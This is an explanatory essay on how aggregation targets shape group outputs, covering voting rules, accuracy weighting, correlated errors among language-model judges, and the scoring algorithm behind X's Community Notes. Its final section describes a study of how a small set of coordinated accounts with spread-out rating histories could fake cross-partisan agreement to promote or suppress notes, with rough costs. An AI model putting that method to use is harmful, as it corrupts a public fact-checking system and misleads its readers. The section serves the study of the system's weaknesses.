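# What an AI should optimise when it decides whose views shape a group's answer

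## How the choice of target changes whose views count

An aggregator is a system that turns many people's judgments into one output, such as a published note, a statement, a summary or a probability. Elections and juries do this with ballots and a counting rule. Software now does it where few people would think of it as voting. On the social network X, an algorithm uses volunteers' ratings to decide which fact-checking notes appear under a post. Language models draft statements on behalf of groups of citizens and condense thousands of comments on a proposed rule into a few pages. Forecasting systems weight people and machines by their track records and publish a single probability.

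Each of these systems has a target, which its builders designed it to maximise and use to judge how well it works. The target may be agreement across a political divide, the endorsement a model predicts from a group, proportional representation, or accuracy. Changing the target can change the output even when the people and their opinions stay the same, because it changes whose views count.

### Four places where an aggregator exercises power

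An aggregator uses filters, which are steps that admit some people or items and exclude others. It weights the admitted judgments, equally or unequally, and selects a winner. A person or model then writes the output and decides which reasons and qualifications to keep.

Filters are easy to overlook because they act before any counting starts. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, imagine a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. Someone lists each of the Chinese restaurant's two floors as a separate option. Its supporters split evenly, 26% to a floor, so under a rule that counts only first choices the Indian restaurant wins with 48%, even though nobody's taste in food has changed. Conitzer and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common when the options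 are a chatbot's draft answers.

Equal weighting is called anonymity in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. A rule is anonymous if any two voters could swap ballots without changing the result. Anonymity still leaves a lot open at the selection step. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three anonymous rules produce different winners from the same ballots. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins. Under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, B wins.

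The writing step is newer, and *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can go wrong. It describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory, and later writes opinions from that memory without consulting the user again. Opinions written this way resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic (0.745 against 0.649, on a measure of textual similarity where identical texts score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that, before any agent voted, the model's own habits were already displacing some of what the users thought.

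### Targets, proxies and kinds of question

A computer can rarely measure the target itself, so builders choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, and the aggregator maximises that. For example, ratings of "helpful" can stand in for truth, although people also find a note helpful because it is well written or embarrasses an opponent.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining human preferences, gives a more everyday example. A smart pantry detects that its owner eats Doritos whenever they are there and infers a preference for them, though the owner would rather eat something healthier and gives in to habit. The chapter also mentions studies in which doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire. A system that learned from all those prescriptions equally would pick up the effects of fatigue as well as the doctors' medical judgment.

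It is easier to tell how far a proxy has drifted on some questions than on others. Events will show whether inflation exceeds 3% next year, and evidence can establish whether a minister spoke the words in a video clip. Evidence about traffic and air quality bears on whether a city should close a road to cars, but neither evidence nor events can settle that question. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) sets out two views of voting that match this division. On one view, people's preferences are simply their own, and voting is a way to find a compromise. On the other, some option really is better and each vote is a noisy estimate of which one it is, so counting votes is a form of measurement.

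Many questions mix the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a parliament deciding whether to give the health system more money. The right answer, if there is one, depends on both empirical and normative facts, and some critics doubt that normative facts exist. The entry adds that political questions are often ambiguous. In a presidential election, for example, the question may be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. A fact-checking note raises the same problem on a small scale, since evidence can show that the note is true but not that the post needed it.

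A question of value can also be made to look like a question of fact. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest that where no correct choice exists, "correct" can be defined as whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. A small panel can then be right or wrong about the majority's view. This definition is useful, but it makes majority rule the target.

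### Four standards for comparing aggregators

Accuracy is how often an aggregator's outputs match an answer that is correct regardless of the procedure used. It applies only to questions that have such an answer.

Legitimacy is the quality of a procedure that gives people who dislike its result a reason to accept it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, draw on political theory to divide it in two. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it took input from the right people and counted it properly, and output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other processes and look like good compromises. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to measure something close to this in a randomised experiment with 181 crowd-workers. All the participants met decisions that went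 against their stated preferences, but those who explored a display of other people's predicted positions on workplace policies, with recordings of the experiences behind them, rated the process as more legitimate. The study's decisions changed no laws, and it measured perceived legitimacy, which an attractive display might raise just as much for an unfair procedure.

Transparency to participants is the extent to which people can see how the system represented and counted them, and can check the result. Fulay and colleagues' display placed each user on the map, showed the interview excerpts that other people would see, and included a button for disputing the prediction. Ordinary training on human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and training steers the model towards the preferred ones, offers little of this transparency because, as Klingefjord and colleagues point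 out, nobody can easily trace how a particular comparison affected the finished model.

Resistance to manipulation is the effort it takes to change the output without changing anyone's honest judgment. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 4, closer to what that person wanted, but the median stays at 6. Conitzer and colleagues use this case to show that the choice of formula can remove a temptation to lie. However, a theorem from the 1970s implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. Online, one person can also manipulate the output by opening several accounts.

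These standards can conflict. Keeping the rule secret can make manipulation somewhat harder, because voters who do not know the rule have less scope to vote strategically. But secrecy reduces transparency, and that loss is not worthwhile if the rule leaks.

### Ten raters, three winners

Ten raters form two camps, L1 to L6 and R1 to R4. On earlier questions with known answers, L1, L2 and R1 were right 90% of the time and the other seven 55% of the time. The aggregator will now publish one of three statements. Each rater backs or opposes each statement, and may back more than one.

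| Statement | Backers | Head count | Camp shares multiplied | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L1–L6, R4 | 7 | 6/6 × 1/4 = 0.25 | +2.8 |
| B | L3–L6, R2, R3 | 6 | 4/6 × 2/4 = 0.33 | −5.6 |
| C | L1, L2, R1 | 3 | 2/6 × 1/4 = 0.08 | +5.2 |

On a head count, A wins. It has the whole of the larger camp behind it and needs only one rater from the smaller.

B wins when the aggregator multiplies the two camps' shares of support. This is a simple form of bridging, which rewards items supported by people who usually disagree with each other. X's Community Notes uses a statistical model for the same purpose. A statement that one camp rejects entirely scores zero, no matter how popular it is in the other. Each R rater moves their camp's share by a quarter and each L rater by a sixth, so each member of the smaller camp has more influence.

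C wins if the aggregator weights each vote by ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the rater's past accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm, and subtracts the opponents' total weight from the backers'. A 90% accurate rater has a weight of 2.20, and a 55% accurate rater has a weight of 0.20. Three 90% raters back C and seven 55% raters oppose it, so C's score is 3 × 2.20 − 7 × 0.20 = +5.2. Each of the three more accurate raters outweighs the other seven combined, whose weights total 1.4.

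Each rule also depends on a person's decision or estimate. If the designer had placed L6 in the R camp, the multiplied shares would be 0.40 for A and 0.36 for B, and A would win. If the accurate three were really right less than about 73% of the time, A would overtake C on log-odds.

The rules also differ in what an attacker needs. On a head count, two new accounts are enough to put B ahead. With multiplied shares, one new account that passes for an R rater and backs A raises A to 0.40 and lowers B to 0.27. Log-odds weighting gives a newcomer no weight if it assumes newcomers are 50% accurate, so an attacker must first build or buy a record. One account with a record of 90% accuracy, backing A and opposing C, would then make A the winner.

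### Why log-odds weights are optimal for independent voters

Suppose raters vote yes or no on whether a statement is true, and the odds are even before anyone votes. A rater who is right with probability p, on true and false statements alike, votes yes with probability p if the statement is true and 1−p if it is false. A yes vote from that rater therefore multiplies the odds that the statement is true by p/(1−p), and a no vote divides them by the same factor. If the raters err independently of one another, the factors from their votes multiply together.

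For C, three yes votes from raters who are right 90% of the time multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and seven no votes from raters who are right 55% of the time divide them by about 4.1. The resulting odds are roughly 179 to 1, a probability above 99%. The odds are about 16 to 1, or 94%, for A and 1 to 267 for B. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of the log-odds weights, and a positive total means that the statement is more likely true than false. Since the sign of the total picks the more likely answer for every pattern of votes, no other rule can be wrong less often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982 and give a short proof along these lines.

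Shapley and Grofman illustrate the gain with five independent voters whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best single voter is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. Weighted voting reaches 92.7% because the two strong voters decide the result when they agree, and the three weaker voters improve accuracy by breaking the tie when they disagree.

A rater's weight depends only on their own accuracy, not on who else is in the group. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that, since a person who is reliably wrong is informative. When everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and a head count is the optimal rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that this also holds for questions with more than two options. So if everyone in the group were equally accurate, A would win on accuracy as well as on a head count.

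Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to relax. If only one statement in ten of this kind is true, the aggregator adds ln(1/9), or −2.2, to every score, so A drops to +0.6 and C to +3.0. Unknown accuracies are harder to handle. Someone who has answered five out of five questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a smaller weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which stays finite but cannot make full use of one outstanding expert.

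### What fails when errors are correlated

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption. In the example, suppose that L1, L2 and R1 all backed C because they had read the same news report, but judged A separately. Their three votes for C then provide only as much evidence as one. Counting them as one lowers C's score from +5.2 to +0.8, odds of about 2 to 1, so A wins with +2.8. The weights were correct for each rater's record, but the original sum counted the same evidence three times.

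Secret ballots do not prevent this. People who never influence one another still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) review work going back to the 1980s in which a single influential source limits a group's accuracy, however large the group becomes.

A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n−1)r), where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between them. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of just 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is no steadier than that of about ten independent ones.

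Language models are an especially bad case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority; the real panel managed 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. Weighting by accuracy hardly helped. Across four datasets, the established aggregation methods that Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. ("Correct" here meant the majority label of 100 human annotators, so the benchmark has a proxy of its own.)

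Legal questions produced much the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average. Newer models may not fix this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors.

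A voting rule can try to account for dependence between voters. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated the error correlations among 28 language models from half of their test questions and predicted committees' losses on the other half. Their predictions accounted for 97% of the variation, compared with 84% when they assumed independence. For human groups, Shapley and Grofman propose sorting voters into blocs that share influences, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then applying log-odds weights to the blocs. In the ten-rater example, suppose that L1 and L2 always vote alike, as do L3 to L6 among themselves. Treating each set as one voter lowers A from +2.8 to zero, or even odds, because much of its support came from one camp whose votes were not independent. C keeps its +3.6. Bridging therefore also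 has some claim to accuracy, since agreement between people with different sources is better evidence than agreement among people who share them.

The repair requires knowing who shares what, and a table of pairwise correlations may not be enough. Braha and de Aguiar cite Kaniovski's result that groups with the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Dependence can even make agreement a sign of error. Shapley and Grofman construct a trio in which one unidentified member is certain to be wrong, so a unanimous vote is always wrong, while a two-to-one split is good evidence for the majority's answer.

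Even a perfect correction for correlation would only improve the estimate of which statement is true. A newsroom checking a claim has good reason to want that estimate. A council seeking a text that both camps can accept has reason to prefer B, and a club whose members have agreed to count as equals has reason to prefer A. Stanford calls the choice of aggregation method "itself a value judgment". Each of the three rules is a defensible target, and we cannot choose between them by arithmetic.

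## X's Community Notes: scoring agreement across a divide

On X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a bridging algorithm selects which ones every user sees. Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, and it went worldwide in 2023. By June 2026, 1,408,000 users had written or rated at least one note, according to an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), whose first version gave lower figures. Meta now runs its own version of the programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

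Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), all of whom worked at Twitter, described the algorithm in *Birdwatch*. They gave it two targets. Notes should inform readers, making them less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and a broad cross-section of users should find them helpful. The algorithm has no data on what readers believe or on whether a note is true, so it uses contributors' ratings as a proxy for both targets.

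### From proposal to display

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, nearly always with a link to a source. Since July 2025, outside developers' AI programs have also been able to submit notes, which people rate in the same way. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025), contributors need a six-month history on X and a verified phone number, and they must rate notes well before they can write them. In the paper's data, which cover 1.8 million notes up to mid-2025, the most active tenth of note writers wrote 58% of the notes.

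Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. In the pilot, most of them came across notes while using Twitter normally, so an account's followers were especially likely to rate the notes on its posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority gives a disproportionate share of the ratings and is much more polarised than contributors in general. When the researchers reran X's algorithm with different pools of raters, it selected different notes to show.

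The algorithm then filters the raters. In the 2022 version, it ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings, gave every note a provisional verdict, and checked how often each rater's early ratings had matched those verdicts. It dropped raters who matched less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poorly received notes. These last two filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They resemble the accuracy weights in the ten-rater example, except that accuracy here means agreement with the algorithm's own provisional verdicts. Somebody who often disagrees with those verdicts loses influence whether or not they are right. X argues that giving more weight to people who are good at predicting what people with different viewpoints will find helpful improves the scores and hinders manipulation.

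X rescores all notes about once an hour. A note needs at least five ratings to get a verdict, and until then its status is Needs More Ratings. If a note qualifies as helpful, X holds it back for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 if another model predicts that it will soon lose that status. This delay keeps notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing. The note then becomes Rated Helpful and appears under the post. Rescoring continues until the note is two weeks old, when its status locks. X's *Open-source code* lets anyone rerun the scoring on public data and get the same statuses, which is why outside researchers know so much about the system.

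### Splitting a rating into four parts

The main scorer predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the overall tendency of contributors to rate notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, positive for people who like most notes.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's support that the other terms do not explain. This is the note's score.
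- f_u·f_n is the viewpoint term. Each rater and each note has a position on a single scale, and multiplying the two gives a positive number when they are on the same side of zero and a negative one when they are on opposite sides.

The software works out every position from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce them, and nobody labels raters as left or right. The resulting scale is still political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, compared it with political positions they had estimated from the members of parliament people follow. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. Across the 13 countries they studied, the scale captured each country's main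 political divide.

To fit the model, the software minimises

Σ(actual − predicted)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)

where the sum covers every rating. The first part penalises bad predictions. The others penalise large values of the parameters, a standard precaution called regularisation, which stops the model from reading too much into a few ratings. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so when either could account for a note's support, the fit attributes most of it to viewpoint.

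Suppose that all of a note's raters sit at +0.8, and that they rate it 0.6 higher than the general tendency and their own leniency would predict. If we hold the raters' positions fixed and assume plenty of ratings, the fit with the smallest penalty explains the extra 0.6 by giving the note a position of 0.57 and an intercept of only 0.14. Now suppose that half of these raters sit at −0.8 instead and like the note just as much. Moving the note towards either side would improve the predictions for one half and worsen them for the other, so the note's position stays at zero and the intercept accounts for the whole 0.6.

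A note is rated Helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its position is within 0.5 of zero. The one-sided note above fails both conditions and the two-sided note passes both, though the two would get the same result from a head count. A note is rated Not Helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or lower. X also applies other conditions, such as raising the threshold for a note that gets an unexpected number of "Incorrect" ratings from people the model predicted were unlikely to give them (X, 2025).

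### How many ratings are enough

The penalty on intercepts also makes the threshold depend on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out the relationship:

i_n = r·k/(k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the average rating left over after subtracting the other three terms. The effect is the same as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. The 8.97 is 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. A note with r = 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, one with r = 0.6 needs 18, one with r = 0.5 needs 36, and one with r = 0.4 cannot reach it with any number of ratings.

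This protects the system from a handful of early enthusiasts, but it also holds back notes that few people see. Laprevotte reconstructed the scorer and found 529,847 notes that passed every main condition except the intercept. About a third of them already had an r of at least 0.40, so they could eventually have been published with more ratings of the same kind. Notes labelled "Needs More Ratings" often don't get them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third day.

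A favourable rating can even lower a note's score. A note with 18 ratings and an r of 0.6 has leftover ratings that add up to 10.8, which gives an intercept of 10.8/26.97, just over 0.40. If a lenient contributor whose predicted rating was 0.8 then marks the note helpful, the total rises by only 0.2 while the count rises by one. The intercept falls to 11.0/27.97, or 0.39, and the note no longer qualifies. Support from the note's own side can also lower its score because the fit may then attribute more of the earlier support to viewpoint.

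This makes some sense, since a rating that the model could have predicted is weak evidence about the note. But it means that contributors who click "helpful" cannot know whether they are helping the note. Like instant runoff voting, the scoring method lacks what social choice theorists call monotonicity, the property that extra support never makes an option lose.

In November 2025 X added another scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, links the change to complaints that notes appeared too slowly.

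### What notes do once they appear

Wojcik and colleagues ran survey experiments on Twitter users who were not in the programme. Some saw a potentially misleading post alone, others saw it with a note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In December 2021, notes selected by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree, compared with 22% for notes selected by the older rule, which published a note once 84% of its ratings were favourable. The 41% figure probably overstates bridging's effect, because the team used this survey to choose among candidate algorithms. A new survey in April 2022, using 46 notes, was a fairer test and found a reduction of about 26%.

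In the same surveys, the notes made no significant difference when respondents judged whether the post was accurate instead of whether they agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people accepted the correction but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, although bridging had improved on the baselines by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and only about three among Democrats.

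Evidence from live posts supports the same conclusion. In Twitter's own randomised experiment, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts concerned. Laprevotte cites later studies, from 2024 and 2025, that found that notes reduced reposts of misleading posts by 45–62%. He also cites a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. That result is impressive, but it concerns a subject where experts have plenty of evidence to check notes against. It does not measure how accurate notes are about wars or election campaigns, or how many accurate notes about vaccines never appeared.

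Most notes arrive too late to affect much of a post's audience. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that between January and March 2025, half of the notes that became Rated Helpful did so within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the post. For January 2023 to May 2025, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report a similar median of 15.3 hours, but a mean of 65.7 hours because some notes come days late. Reposts on X have a half-life of roughly six hours. Laprevotte cites estimates that about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened by the time its note appears, and an earlier study in which the programme's roll-out did little to reduce total engagement with misinformation. A note can therefore halve a post's later reposts and still make only a small difference overall.

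The algorithm causes only part of the delay. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the median wait after somebody submitted a note was 4 hours and 47 minutes. Much of the remaining time seems to pass before anyone has written the note, and changing the scoring would not shorten that time.

### Notes that never appear, and notes that vanish

About one note in ten is ever displayed. By March 2025, 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading were Rated Helpful, 2.81% were Not Helpful, and the other 85.22% had no verdict. Similarly, about 13% of posts that had notes written for them displayed one.

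The average hides large differences between subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted American notes by keyword:

| Subject of the note | Share that became Rated Helpful |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| All American notes | 15.2% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 11.7% |
| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 5.5% |

Of the Elon Musk posts on which contributors had proposed notes, 3% ended up with a visible note. For Kamala Harris's campaign account, the share was below 0.1%. Political posts attract 76.6% of all contributor ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system "fails by design" on the most polarising content. The journal version of their study is titled *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026).

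A low display rate does not by itself prove that X is withholding good notes. People may write worse notes about politics, or attach them to opinions that no evidence could correct. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that on roughly two-thirds of noted posts, at least one contributor had objected that no note was needed. Notes that cite a professional fact-checking organisation provide stronger evidence. In the United States, only 21.3% of these became Rated Helpful, though that is better than average. Some of the others may have been wrong, but it would be surprising if most were.

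Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that X later stopped displaying 30.2% of them. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. Displaying a note increased the number of ratings it received per quarter-hour by 39.3%. Raters with a record of agreeing with the note's author became more favourable after display, while those with a record of disagreeing became less favourable.

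Chuai and colleagues then reran the algorithm without the ratings of people who usually disagreed with the author. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, and the researchers conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. The experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because removing a note's likeliest critics will tend to raise its score whether or not their criticism is fair. Bridging is also supposed to require those critics' agreement. Better evidence is that these raters turned against notes that cited high-quality websites, which is hard to explain as quality control.

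### What changed when bridging replaced majority rule

Contributors know that a note needs support from both sides, which may change how they rate. Twitter switched from the 84% rule to bridging on 28 February 2022 and announced the change in a banner on the rating screen. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

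The researchers fitted the bridging model to both periods. Before the switch, the positions of contributors and notes clustered at opposite ends of the scale. Afterwards, the clusters gradually became less distinct over several months. The researchers also built a network of who had rated whose notes well or badly, and measured its alignment, which is high when contributors split cleanly into two opposing camps. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors rated one another's notes more harshly, but their negative ratings followed the main divide less closely.

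Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra negativity may come from the way contributors earn the right to write notes. A contributor can rate a bad note "not helpful" after spotting one obvious flaw, but has to check a good note's sources to rate it "helpful" properly. People who want to qualify quickly therefore have a reason to look for notes to reject. They did not test this conjecture.

It is also uncertain whether bridging caused the changes. The number of people rating notes rose from 6,155 to 12,813 between the two periods. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on contributors active in both, and polarisation fell among them too. But Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, so the subjects people argued about probably changed as well, and the study does not separate the notes by topic.

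We also don't know whether the notes got better. The researchers had ten outsiders judge each of 160 notes, 80 from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). They drew the notes at random from each period, regardless of the verdict each note had received, so the comparison can show whether contributors were writing better notes but not whether bridging was choosing better ones.

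### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different rule for deciding when a note has enough support, which also serves as a test of whether the 0.40 threshold holds back good notes. The rule keeps X's estimates of the raters but discards its estimates of the note. It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the amount of support, the amount of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. It measures support and opposition against each rater's usual leniency and caps how much any one rater can count.

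The rule publishes a note only if its evidence is at least as strong, on all eight numbers, as the evidence that five earlier notes had when X published them. Stronger evidence means more support, more raters and less opposition. If X ever rejected a note with evidence at least as strong as the candidate's, the candidate has to wait. The candidate also needs a minimum amount of support, equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and must still pass after the rule adds one imaginary, maximally hostile rating to either side. Because the rule adds up support instead of averaging it, a favourable rating can never make a passing note fail.

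He replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using older notes as precedents. He judged quality by population-sampled ratings, which X requests from randomly chosen contributors. People who find a note on their own have usually seen the post because of whom they follow, and often already have a view on it. The rule did not use the sampled ratings in its decisions.

| Who would publish the note | Number of notes | Favourable share of sampled ratings |
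|---|---|---|
| Both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Only X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Only the precedent rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be noise. X is withholding tens of thousands of notes that randomly chosen raters like about as much as some of the notes it publishes. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the precedent rule, because X's own scoring had access to the sampled ratings. On the notes that both would publish, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

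The notes the rule added had a lower favourable share than the 90.8% average for everything X published, partly because the rule admitted some notes before their status locked. About a third of those early notes would have failed the rule's own test on the final evidence. If the rule had waited for the lock, it would have added 22,351 notes with a favourable share of 91.0%, about the same as X's average.

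X might get similar gains by adjusting what it already has. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, lowering the intercept threshold let in worse notes than the precedent rule did, by 3.4 percentage points where the two disagreed. Loosening the scorer that X introduced in November 2025 let in slightly better notes than the precedent rule, by 2.1 points. These results are better evidence that the threshold withholds good notes than that precedents are the best way to find them. The reconstruction also cannot show how contributors would have reacted to the extra notes, and Chuai and colleagues' results suggest that some of those notes would have come under attack as soon as they appeared. In Laprevotte's simulations, the precedent rule made it harder for coordinated accounts to suppress notes but easier for them to promote notes.

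The rule would probably do little for the most divisive subjects. It lowers the number of ratings a note needs but still requires support on both sides comparable to that of earlier published notes. The notes that X published and the rule rejected were more contested than those the rule added, with a median of 15.0% unfavourable ratings compared with 6.4%.

### When one side is wrong

Suppose a post misstates an election result, and most people on one side believe it. A contributor adds a note with the official count. The believers rate the note unhelpful and the other side rates it helpful. Now suppose the post is correct and the note is a partisan smear, which its author's side rates helpful and the other side rates unhelpful. The two notes can receive identical ratings, in which case they also receive identical scores. The model attributes the support to viewpoint in both cases, and X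 publishes neither note. A note's accuracy raises its intercept only to the extent that it persuades people inclined to disagree to rate the note helpful.

This makes a published note more informative than a missing one. As in the ten-rater example, agreement between camps is better evidence than agreement within one, and the vaccine study is consistent with this. But an unpublished note may be false, badly worded, unnecessary, little seen, or true and unwelcome to one side. Agreement can also mislead if both sides share a mistake. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups might rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe.

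The gap between "helpful" and true also has a benefit. Wojcik and colleagues point out that readers may dismiss a well-sourced note because it seems combative or is hard to read, so an author who wants a note to appear has to write it in a way that opponents can accept. However, this also means raters can reject an accurate note because of its tone.

The designers valued precision, which means publishing few bad notes, over recall, which means missing few good ones, so they set the heavier penalty on intercepts. They were worried about the risk "to our community and reputation" if low-quality notes became more visible. This is a reasonable concern for a new programme whose notes appear under other people's posts, since one prominent false correction could do a lot of damage. They also wrote that, in an extreme case, this choice might leave the system good at picking notes only on trivial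 topics, though in 2022 they were still seeing good notes on contentious ones.

Publishing a bad note and withholding a good one affect different people. A bad note draws complaints from the post's author and makes the company look foolish. When X withholds a good note, readers cannot tell a post that nobody has questioned from one whose correction is still marked Needs More Ratings.

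## Coordinated attempts to fake agreement on Community Notes

X's algorithm infers each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings, which makes bridging harder to manipulate than a simple vote count. A hundred accounts that always rate alike get similar viewpoint scores, so the algorithm discounts most of their support. But if a group runs accounts with different rating histories and has them all back the same note, their support looks like agreement between opponents.

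Groups can fake agreement because the algorithm infers people's viewpoints only from their behaviour, and people can choose how to behave. A programmer could not simply fix this. A group can also vote down a good note, which takes less pretence because a note needs support from both sides.

### How few ratings can promote a note

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested how far a small group could go in faking agreement on Community Notes. The team came from Stanford and X's Community Notes staff, and presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They ran every test offline, using X's public data up to January 2025, which covered 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings.

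They first simulated 100 accounts that tried to spread across the viewpoint scale from −0.5 to +0.5. The accounts covered the range from −0.4 to +0.4, wide enough to look like a politically mixed group. The team then estimated how many extra ratings each note would need to pass the 0.40 threshold, using notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

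| Notes with an intercept below | Raters between −0.4 and +0.4 | Raters between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 10.7% of notes below the median, assumes that attackers can occupy positions that some real contributors hold but the simulated accounts did not reach. For the positions those accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Almost all of these notes came from the second-lowest quarter, so the attack rarely lifts the worst notes. A group could also use the same method to publish an accurate note that one side refuses to accept.

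The team also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, just as some favourable ratings lower it. If we hold the raters' positions fixed, scoring a note means drawing the best-fitting line through its ratings, with the raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The note's score is the intercept, the line's height at zero. A single "not helpful" rating from someone far out on the side that likes the note can tilt the line so that it is higher at zero.

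Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost an attacker $30.50, nearly all of it for phone numbers at $3 per account per month. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating histories, which would add about $50 at the wage they assume. Accounts must also be six months old, but neither the wait nor the expense would deter a political campaign.

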